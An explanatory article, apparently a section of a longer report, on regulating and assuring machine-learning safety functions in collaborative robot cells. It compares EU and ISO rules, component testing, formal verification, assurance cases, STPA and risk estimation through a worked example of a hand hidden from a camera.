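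Official guidance on AI safety functions is still incomplete. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Commission had released only four chapters of its guide by November 2026, none of them about AI safety functions. In October, the editorial group had not fully approved its draft on that subject. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) lists a recommendation sheet from the notified bodies on the two machine-learning categories. None of this guidance is legally binding. A manufacturer who plans to sell a learned safety function in 2027 would do well to ask a notified body before finishing the design.

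### Standards for robots and for AI in safety functions

ISO 10218 has one part for the robot and another for the finished application. Integrators used to have to read it together with ISO/TS 15066, which contains the protective distance and the contact limits, but the 2025 edition includes the main content of that specification.

ISO 10218 contains no specific requirements for machine learning. By default, a network that triggers the protective stop must reach performance level d, like any other technology, but integrators have no agreed method for showing that it does. In the EU, authorities presume that a product that meets a standard the Commission has listed in the Official Journal also meets the corresponding legal requirements, but only those the standard covers. Conformity with ISO 10218 could therefore support a claim about the arm's speed limit, but not one about the network's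 training.

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) addressed machine learning more directly in TR 5469, a technical report from 2024 on AI and functional safety. It classifies AI by its role in the system:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in a robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A | Part of the safety-related system | A network that triggers the protective stop |
| B | Used only while engineers develop the system | A tool that helps to write the safety software |
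| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it | A sorting network whose errors make the scanner intervene more often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Software that counts full boxes |

Level C is easy to overlook. Suppose an independent scanner fails to stop the arm in one of every 1,000 dangerous approaches. If a worse sorting network doubles the number of dangerous approaches, it also doubles the number of contacts, even though the scanner hasn't changed.

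The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Engineers can handle the first with existing functional-safety standards. The second doesn't fully fit those standards, but additional methods can make up for the difference. For the third, no known methods are sufficient. A deep network that detects hands would be in the second class at best, because engineers can't review its learned rules the way they review ordinary code.

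TR 5469 is a technical report, so it only gives information. The TS 22440 series builds on it, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The series should give manufacturers and notified bodies a common basis for discussing evidence, but a technical specification does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with EU law.

### Guidance for whole organisations

ISO/IEC 23894, published in 2023, applies to AI the general risk-management standard ISO 31000 and its broader definition of risk. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also from 2023, groups an organisation's risk-management work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Both are voluntary and apply to any kind of AI, including systems with no moving parts, such as hospital software and purchasing agents.

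Neither contains a stopping distance, a force limit or a maximum failure rate, so an engineer can't use them to show that a robot cell is safe. They are more useful for deciding who is responsible for what. For example, somebody needs the authority to reject a retrained network, and somebody has to check whether a supplier has changed its model. A machine-safety assessor may assume that these people exist, but a factory can pass its acceptance test without appointing them.

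### The United States and Japan

The United States has no federal counterpart to the Machinery Regulation. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) mainly regulates employers, who must guard dangerous machines and keep workplaces free from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious harm. OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. The industry's voluntary standard, ANSI/A3 R15.06, adopts ISO 10218 for the US. No general federal rule requires an independent body to assess a protective stop that relies on machine learning before it is sold, so more depends on the employer's own checks and on what happens after an accident.

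Japan also regulates the employer's use of the robot. Its safety ordinance requires a fence or an equivalent measure where contact with an industrial robot could endanger a worker. Since 2013, the labour ministry has accepted work without a fence if a risk assessment shows no such danger or if the installation meets ISO 10218. Robots whose motors are all rated at 80 watts or less are exempt from the special rules for industrial robots. This threshold is simple to check, but it doesn't depend on what the robot holds or how it detects people. Japan's AI law of 2025 mainly promotes the technology and has no equivalent of Article 9 of the EU AI Act.

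### Two versions of the sorting cell

Fraunhofer Italia's own cell may be exempt from the Machinery Regulation, which excludes machinery built for research and temporary use in laboratories. Suppose a company sells a copy to a European factory in February 2027. In one version, the cell uses machine learning only to sort the objects, and a laser scanner triggers the protective stop. In the other, the company replaces the scanner with a neural network that detects hands.

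| | Learning only sorts | Learning also triggers the protective stop |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before sale | By the manufacturer | By a notified body for the learned stop, if it counts as self-evolving |
| High-risk under the AI Act from August 2028 | No | Yes, if the learned stop needs independent assessment |
| New AI requirements by August 2028 | None | Risk management, data, oversight, logs and monitoring, through the Machinery Regulation |
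| Usage level in TR 5469 | C | A for the stop, C for the sorting |

In the first version, a wrong classification can send the arm towards the worker's hand, so one could argue that the classifier is a safety component under the amended AI Act. Even then, it would not be high-risk, because it performs no safety function and therefore needs no independent assessment. For now, the AI Act requires little of the factory beyond measures to support its staff's understanding of AI.

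However, the classifier keeps learning, so the manufacturer has to show that nothing it learns could create a hazardous situation. The most practical way to show this is to use the worst-case assessment that holds for any classifier.

In the second version, the hand-detecting network can hardly be allowed to learn during use, because any update might make it miss hands it used to detect. If the manufacturer fixes the network before sale, whether a notified body must be involved depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which is unresolved. Either way, the stop must be reliable enough for the risk. The bound calculated for Thumm and colleagues' camera system shows how difficult that is to demonstrate.

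A third design keeps the scanner and lets the network slow the arm before the scanner would stop it. If the network fails, the worker still has the scanner's full protection. The manufacturer could reasonably describe the network as a way to avoid abrupt stops and treat it as part of the production equipment, but the risk assessment must then not count the network as protection against injury. If the manufacturer shortens the scanner's protective distance because the network usually slows the arm in time, a network failure endangers the worker, so the network becomes a safety component even if the manual describes it as production equipment.

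## How does risk management compare with other ways of assuring safety?

Risk management is the broadest of the common approaches to safety, and it relies on the others for much of its evidence. Engineers can use fixed rules, component tests, proofs and structured arguments in a single risk assessment. But they still must decide whether a learned component may count as protection for the worker.

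One hazard in the simulated cell of Adigun and colleagues shows how the approaches differ. After the conveyor belt and the arm sped up, the worker's left hand was very close to the arm and partly out of the camera's view. If the network misses the hand, the arm may hit it at full speed.

### Following fixed rules

Designers who follow fixed rules do not have to foresee hazards such as a worker's hidden hand. A contact limit or a required performance level applies to every robot cell, including those whose designers were inexperienced or short of time. Such rules draw on past accidents and measurements, and an inspector can check many of them with simple instruments. A manufacturer also can't avoid them by estimating risk optimistically, which is an advantage because practitioners often disagree about the probability of harm.

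Rules such as ISO 10218 work well for conventional safeguards like a force limit, which protects a person's hand whether or not a camera can see it. They help much less if a neural network triggers the stop. ISO 10218 does not specify, for example, how many partly hidden hands the training images should contain. According to Adigun and colleagues, standards for testing AI exist, but nobody has worked out how to fit these tests into the risk assessment a robot needs for certification.

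Rules also change slowly. ISO published the previous edition of its robot standard in 2011 and the current one in 2025. Neural networks became the usual way to find people in images during those 14 years.

### Testing the component

Engineers can test a network on thousands of labelled images in minutes, and repeating the test with the same images and network should give nearly the same result. They can therefore compare suppliers and check every update before installing it. They can also skip the simulation if a network scores poorly, because a network that does badly on stored images usually fails in the closed loop too.

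A good overall benchmark score can mask poor performance on partly hidden hands. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 images of hands, and in 200 of them the hand is partly hidden behind the robot's arm. The network misses 10 of the visible hands and 40 of the hidden ones. Its overall miss rate is 0.5 per cent, but it misses one in five hidden hands. Testers can report the miss rate for hidden hands separately if they have thought of that case. Even then, they will not know from the benchmark how often the arm hides a hand during normal work, or what the arm does after a miss.

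Some testers try to be thorough by measuring neuron coverage, the share of the network's internal units that the tests activate. But a test set could activate every unit without including a case where a hand is hidden. Adigun and colleagues cite findings that measuring neuron coverage does not help to uncover real-world problems.

Testing parts separately can also miss hazards that involve more than one part. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, describe this problem for the US Department of Defense. A security team may check a robot for ordinary software weaknesses while a safety board checks the reliability of its mechanical parts. Both may approve the robot without considering that a manipulated image could make it move dangerously.

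### Proving that no dangerous sequence exists

In formal verification, engineers describe the cell and its safety requirements in a mathematical language, and a computer searches for any sequence of events that would break a requirement. A proof covers every situation in the model, not only those that somebody has tested. This makes the method attractive for rare combinations of events, such as a belt speeding up just as the worker reaches behind the arm.

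According to Huck and colleagues, the main method of this kind for industrial robot cells is SAFER-HRC. In *SAFER-HRC* (2016), Askarpour, Mandrioli and colleagues adapt the modules of a generic model to the cell and analyse hazards according to known standards. They write the model in TRIO, a logic for statements about time, and use a program called Zot to search it for dangerous sequences up to a chosen length. In later work, they gave the modelled worker a wide range of possible behaviour, and Askarpour (2019) added plausible mistakes and tried the method on two real cases.

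Suppose the arm must always stop before it touches a hand. If the engineers model the network as detecting every hand, Zot may find no violation, but the result will apply only to a perfect network. If they model it as able to miss a hand behind the arm, Zot will return a sequence in which the hand disappears from view and the arm keeps moving. The engineers could then add a fixed speed cap and prove that the controller never commands a higher speed, whatever the network's output.

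Engineers can also prove facts about the network itself, usually that small changes to one image will not change its output. Such a proof gives some protection against sensor noise, but it does not cover cases where an arm hides half a hand, because that changes a large part of the image completely.

Analysing a formal model can be quick. When Huck and colleagues compared simple formal models of two workplaces with a detailed simulator, deriving the dangerous behaviour from the models took at most a second, while simulating 500 sequences took about half an hour. Most of the effort goes into building the model. Askarpour (2020), in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics*, explains that detailed models of human thinking require specialist training and have to be simplified for each application before a checker can handle them.

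### Arguing that the system is safe

Supporters of assurance cases point out that no single test or proof covers a whole robot cell. An assurance case states a claim, such as "the arm will not injure a hand", breaks it into smaller claims, and links each of these to evidence. A reviewer who doubts the result can find the weak step. With a folder of unconnected test reports, the reviewer would have to guess how the manufacturer reached its conclusion.

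AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, applies this idea to learned components. It has six stages, and each adds a part of the argument. For the hand detector, the team would first define what the network contributes to safety. It would then set measurable requirements, such as locating a half-hidden hand to within 10 centimetres. The team would show that the training images include enough half-hidden hands and justify how it trained the network. Testers would verify the network on images not used in development. Finally, the team would check the network inside the cell and plan how to notice when an assumption no longer holds.

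This way, the requirements, the data and the tests all cover the hidden hand. But AMLAS starts from the safety requirements for the whole system. If nobody has noticed that the arm can block the camera, the team could complete all six stages without any images of a hidden hand.

Bloomfield and Rushby also use assurance cases, but they distrust arguments that depend on a network whose inner workings nobody fully understands. They describe a spectrum of arguments, from those that rely fully on a carefully trained and tested network to those that rely only on simpler parts to keep the system safe. AMLAS would help a team argue that the network will detect the hand, whereas Bloomfield and Rushby would prefer an argument that the hand is safe even if the network misses it.

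### Treating accidents as failures of control

In the simulated cell, the belt, the arm and the camera could all be working as designed when the arm hits the hand. Bloomfield and Rushby call such accidents system failures and include several plane crashes and nuclear accidents among them. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, is a method for finding them. It treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken.

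The analysts first decide which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what feedback comes back. After that, they consider four ways in which each command could be unsafe. The results for the command "brake the arm" might look like this:

| Unsafe command | Example with the hidden hand |
|---|---|
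| The controller does not brake when it should | The arm blocks the camera's view of the hand |
| The controller brakes when braking is harmful | The arm stops while pressing the hand against the belt, and holds it there |
| The controller brakes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The network detects the hand only when it comes out from behind the arm |
| The controller stops braking too soon or brakes for too long | The hand slips out of view, and the arm starts again |

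Engineers can easily overlook the second row because they tend to think of a stop as safe. The analysts then look for causes and turn them into requirements. They might add a release mechanism for trapped hands and a rule that the arm must not restart solely because the network no longer detects a hand.

The diagram also includes people. A production manager who raises the belt speed is giving a command, and a safety engineer who does not hear about it is missing feedback. Without estimating any probabilities, analysts using STPA could therefore arrive at a rule that nobody may raise the belt speed beyond the assessed range without a new assessment.

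They can still miss influences that the diagram leaves out, such as the operator's own movements in the welding cell of Lesage and Alexander.

For learned components, the diagram also needs to include the development process. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 31 papers, three of which dealt with collaborative robots. Only two of the 31 modelled development as well as the system in operation. An ordinary STPA would probably find that the network can fail to detect a hand, but it could easily miss that somebody had deleted blurred and half-hidden hands from the training images because they were hard to label.

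Qi and colleagues propose DeepSTPA, which adds the developers' decisions and the layers inside the network to STPA's control diagram. For an emergency braking system, it identified specifying an incomplete reward function as an unsafe action by the developer. Analysts need more time and more knowledge of machine learning for DeepSTPA than for STPA.

### Keeping learning out of safety functions

Engineers can avoid most of these difficulties by letting the network sort objects without relying on it to protect anyone. They can then use established methods to calculate how reliable the safeguards are. Retraining the network does not invalidate the calculation as long as the safeguards cover anything the arm might do. If the network misses the hidden hand, the worker is no worse off than with no network.

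This works only if a conventional safeguard suits the task. In the sorting cell, the worker stands at the belt and reaches in often, so a scanner that stops the arm whenever somebody is near might stop it for most of the shift. A speed cap would be more practical. For the Panda research arm and a blunt tool, the speed limit for a trapped hand was about 0.42 metres per second. An arm capped at that speed could not keep up with a belt moving at 0.5 metres per second, so the firm would have to slow the belt.

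Supporters would reply that this is the right result, because the faster belt created the hazard. That is a strong answer for a robot cell, but a weaker one for machines that need learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car, which has to recognise other vehicles, and accept that such a system is difficult to guard without using AI to perceive its surroundings. A robot arm on a bench is easier to guard, because it can move slowly or stop without knowing what is in front of it.

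### What risk management adds

A risk assessment of the hidden hand would use domain features such as belt speed and hand position to estimate how often the arm comes too close. Suppose that simulations in which situations occur as often as they do in reality show a distance violation in 2 per cent of work cycles at a belt speed of 0.5 metres per second, and in 0.1 per cent at 0.3 metres per second. Slowing the belt would remove 95 per cent of the violations but reduce output by 40 per cent. A second camera behind the arm would cost €400 and remove 80 per cent of the violations at full speed.

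The engineers should install the camera, but 0.4 per cent of cycles would still have a violation. They then have to decide whether the arm moves gently enough for that to be acceptable or whether the belt must slow down as well. None of the other approaches is designed to compare measures this way. But the answer depends on estimates, and those depend on how well the simulation represents the cell.

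| Approach | What it asks for | Evidence it yields | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The cell meets published limits | Measurements and certificates | Dangers that the rules do not cover | Limits that may be stricter than a cell needs |
| Component tests | The network does well on a set of images | Error rates | How the arm affects the view, and what happens after an error | Collecting and labelling images |
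| Formal verification | No sequence in the model breaks a requirement | A proof or a counterexample | Anything outside the model | Skilled modelling of each cell |
| Assurance case | A reasoned argument for a stated claim | Claims linked to tests, proofs and records | Doubts that nobody looked for | Writing, review and updates |
| STPA | Every command is safe in its context | Unsafe commands, causes and requirements | Influences outside the diagram, and how often they matter | Analysts' time |
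| No learning in safety functions | Protection works whatever the network does | Conventional reliability data | Harm that the safeguard cannot sense or limit | Slower work or more stops |
| Risk management | The remaining risk is acceptable | Hazards with estimated likelihood and severity | Hazards that nobody listed, and errors in the estimates | Analysis, simulation and repeated assessment |

### Which method finds more hazards?

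Most of the direct comparisons concern STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) also included fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works backwards through combinations of causes. Three groups of seven students each used all three methods, applying each method to a different system: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision warning system. The researchers counted the software safety requirements in the nine group reports.

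| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The first column gives each method's average share of what the students wrote down. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call this recall, but the three averages add up to 100 per cent, so the figure for STPA does not mean that students using it found 44 per cent of the real hazards. STPA produced 36 per cent more requirements than FMEA but took 23 per cent more time, so it produced only about 10 per cent more per minute. A longer list may also contain more trivial items. Most of the students had little experience of safety analysis, and experts might get better results from FMEA.

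In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017), more experienced analysts used both methods on a system that warns a driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not react. They found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA. Both methods identified 13 of the same hazards, so there were 30 distinct hazards in total. STPA gave more detailed causes, including delayed signals between components.

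In this study, one analyst did the FMEA and another used the other method, so the differences in results may be due to the people. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, while the other had about five years in research. The overlap in the hazards they found is more informative than the totals, because either method alone would have missed more than a quarter of the 30 hazards.

The overlap also allows a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If the two analyses were independent and every hazard was equally easy to find, the total number of hazards would be about 21 × 22 / 13 ≈ 36, which leaves five or six undiscovered. In practice, both analysts would tend to find the obvious hazards, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

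Neither study analysed a learned component. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) comes closer by analysing software that generates images from text. For the step that prepares the training data, FMEA produced 22 failure modes and STPA produced 22 unsafe control actions. Both methods showed that a filter for foreign languages might remove new English words, especially those used by particular social groups. Only STPA showed that one team might send filtering requirements to another too late.

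The analogy with the hand detector is close, since a filter for poor images could remove those in which hands are hidden. But the same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily carry over to the other. Each analysis took 10 to 12 hours per stage. Rismani and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept, and it does not show which method would find more hazards in a robot cell.

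Qi and colleagues concluded that DeepSTPA identifies hazards "comprehensively" and ordinary STPA only "partially". They compared their own method with a published STPA of another braking system, and did not count hazards that independent analysts had found. DeepSTPA will produce more entries because its diagram has more boxes and arrows, but a higher count does not show whether the extra entries prevent accidents.

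The robot experiments by Huck and colleagues are more relevant to formal verification, although they tested a method related to SAFER-HRC rather than SAFER-HRC itself. Their simple formal model missed about one in five dangerous sequences in the more complex workplace. Neither workplace had a learned component, which would have made the model harder to write.

These results favour using two different methods over looking for the best one. They also somewhat support using STPA where accidents arise from interactions, as with the hidden hand. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also found STPA preferable to functional hazard analysis for systems with several software-heavy parts. All these studies counted hazards or requirements on paper, and none measured whether fewer people got hurt.

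### Is likelihood worth estimating?

STPA deliberately leaves out likelihood. Its supporters doubt that anyone can assign a meaningful probability to a software design mistake, and a similar doubt applies to a network missing a half-hidden hand. They also worry that a low estimate will end the discussion. An engineer who rates the missed hand "improbable" may never look for a simple remedy.

Without likelihoods, however, the engineers cannot tell which of the 22 unsafe control actions to deal with first. Sulaman and colleagues note that STPA has no step for ranking hazards, while FMEA does, although the usual practice of multiplying ratings is unsound. Engineers also cannot check whether a system meets a required failure rate without estimating its failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby define assurance in terms of how rarely a harmful failure happens, so even sceptics about testing need some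 bound on that frequency.

An uncertain estimate can be good enough for a decision. In the invented example with the failing lamp, the cell broke its distance limit about 0.23 times an hour, or 1.2 times if the lamp failed more often. If only one violation in 10,000 led to contact, contact would occur between 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ times per hour. Both figures are more than 20 times the upper limit for performance level d, so the engineers would need better protection in either case.

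It therefore makes sense to search for hazards without considering their likelihood, and to adopt cheap remedies without waiting for an estimate. Engineers need the estimate when a measure is expensive, when two measures conflict, or when a standard sets a maximum rate. If different plausible estimates would lead to different decisions, they should collect more data or choose the safer option.

### What does a proof about a model say about a workshop?

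Critics of formal verification object that workers do things no modeller has written down. Askarpour largely agrees, conceding that a fully realistic model of a person may not be a reasonable goal and that nobody can foresee everything people will do. Some earlier models assumed that good design rules would prevent human errors, which Askarpour considers unrealistic. A proof based on such a model would not cover a worker who reaches behind the robot's arm to catch a falling cube.

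One option is to assume less about the worker. The controller SARA shield, for example, allows for any movement up to 1.6 metres per second, so its guarantee does not require a list of the actions a worker might take. The guarantee still depends on the worker staying within that speed and on the system having the correct position of the hand. A more cautious model will also stop the arm for movements that the worker was never going to make.

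Another reply is that simulations and risk assessments use models too, as Huck and colleagues note about their own simulator. With a proof, engineers at least have to write down their assumptions, and they can then monitor some of them during use. If the proof assumes a belt speed of at most 0.3 metres per second, a sensor can stop the cell when the belt goes faster.

The critics are right about perception. Rashid's machine-checked proofs, for instance, cover a safety monitor's decisions but not the distances it receives. Making proofs easier or faster to produce would not remove this limit, because the hard part is stating mathematically which images contain a hidden hand. Bloomfield and Rushby regard proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" as speculative. For now, formal verification is more convincing for the logic around a network than for the network's perception.

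### Can a persuasive argument mislead its authors?

People who set out to show that a system is safe may notice supporting evidence more readily than contrary evidence. Leveson has criticised assurance cases for inviting this confirmation bias. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military patrol plane. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that a widespread belief that the aircraft was safe anyway had undermined the work on its safety case.

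The same could happen with the hidden hand. A team that wants to show its network is reliable might collect 100,000 images of hands in plain view and report an impressive detection rate, and the format of an assurance case would not prevent this.

Defenders answer that the format makes bad reasoning easier to find, if somebody looks for it. Authors can list reasons why a claim might be false, such as "the arm blocks the camera", and answer each one. An outsider can then try to add to the list. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose independent assessors partly for this reason. They tried their process on a tool for tagging business documents and a tool for allocating housing support, and interviewed six experts. The results were encouraging but early, and neither tool controlled a machine. Kim and colleagues also point out that most existing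 ways of evaluating AI systems lack evidence that they are usable and effective.

Adigun and colleagues offer a partial remedy. Their algorithm searches for conditions in which the arm comes too close to the worker, so the evidence for the safety claim comes from attempts to disprove it, which is better than collecting successful runs. But the team still chooses the ranges to search and may leave out a camera angle at which the arm would have come too close.

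Someone who fills in a risk matrix or chooses benchmark images can be just as prone to confirmation bias as someone who writes an assurance case, and often leaves less of a record for a reviewer to check. The risk of bias is therefore a good reason to have outsiders challenge the argument in an assurance case, but not to do without one.

### Can an acceptable risk excuse an avoidable one?

Suppose a firm estimates that the hidden hand will cause one minor injury in two million working hours. Its limit is one in a million, so it decides not to buy the €400 camera. A critic would say the firm is using the estimate as an excuse, because it knew about the danger and could have reduced it for very little money.

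Small probabilities can also sound more reassuring than they are. Askarpour illustrates the appeal of probabilistic models with a human action that has a probability far below 0.001 per cent and would be very expensive to guard against. Engineers might reasonably choose a cheaper measure. But if the figure refers to each repetition of a task, the risk also depends on the number of repetitions. If a worker repeats a step 1,000 times a shift for 220 shifts a year, a mistake with a 0.001 per cent probability per repetition would happen about twice a year. At a hundredth of that probability, it would happen about once in 45 years.

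Kapusta and colleagues build their framework around "unacceptable risk" because no system is entirely free of risk. The other approaches also accept some risk, though less visibly. A force limit allows some contact, a system can pass a benchmark despite failing to detect some hands, and a proof holds only while its assumptions do. Risk management at least produces an explicit estimate that workers and inspectors can challenge.

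An estimate below the limit does not justify leaving out the camera, because ISO 12100 requires the greatest practicable risk reduction whenever a cheap and effective measure is available. The critics are right about firms that treat the limit as a target, which is a misuse of the method. Fixed rules are useful here because they set a minimum that no estimate can lower.

### Which approaches combine and which choices remain

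Risk-driven assurance already combines several approaches. Adigun and colleagues derive assurance cases from the risk model, use simulated tests as evidence, and take some conditions, such as the protective distance, from standards. Kapusta and colleagues do something similar for defence systems. Their central claim is that a system will achieve its purpose without unacceptable risk, and they let the developer choose the risk-assessment techniques.

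Formal verification can also be part of risk management. *Safety Assessment of Collaborative Robotics through Automated Formal Verification* (Vicentini, Askarpour and colleagues, 2018) uses it to automate a risk analysis compatible with the usual robot standards. STPA can identify hazards for such an analysis or situations to test. Four of the 31 papers that Qi and colleagues reviewed used STPA to derive test cases.

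For the hidden hand, a team could begin with STPA, which is good for finding interactions between the belt, the arm and the camera. It could then test the network on half-hidden hands and simulate the whole cell to see what happens after a miss. Proving the braking logic correct would also be worthwhile, because that logic is small and has clear rules. The team could then collect the results in an assurance case that shows which of them depend on the same assumption. A small firm may not be able to afford all this, and would do better to buy a slower arm with a fixed force limit than to do every analysis badly.

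Even when engineers combine methods, they sometimes have to choose between them. Suppose the conventional protective distance is 1.09 metres, but the network's predictions would allow the arm to keep moving until the hand is 0.5 metres away. When the hand is 0.8 metres away, the arm has to stop under the conventional rule but could continue under the network's predictions. If it continues, the worker's protection depends on the network, whatever other methods the engineers have used. They can limit that dependence by capping the arm's speed and force, but the cap also reduces the speed advantage of the shorter distance.

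The team also has to choose between a network that learns during work and test results that apply to the network in use.

The team must decide whether a favourable risk estimate may override a rule, as ISO 10218 allows for its default performance levels. Overriding the default may be harmless when a simple device can perform the function. But when a network has to find a half-hidden hand, the team should keep the default, because overriding it would require a much better estimate than engineers can currently provide.
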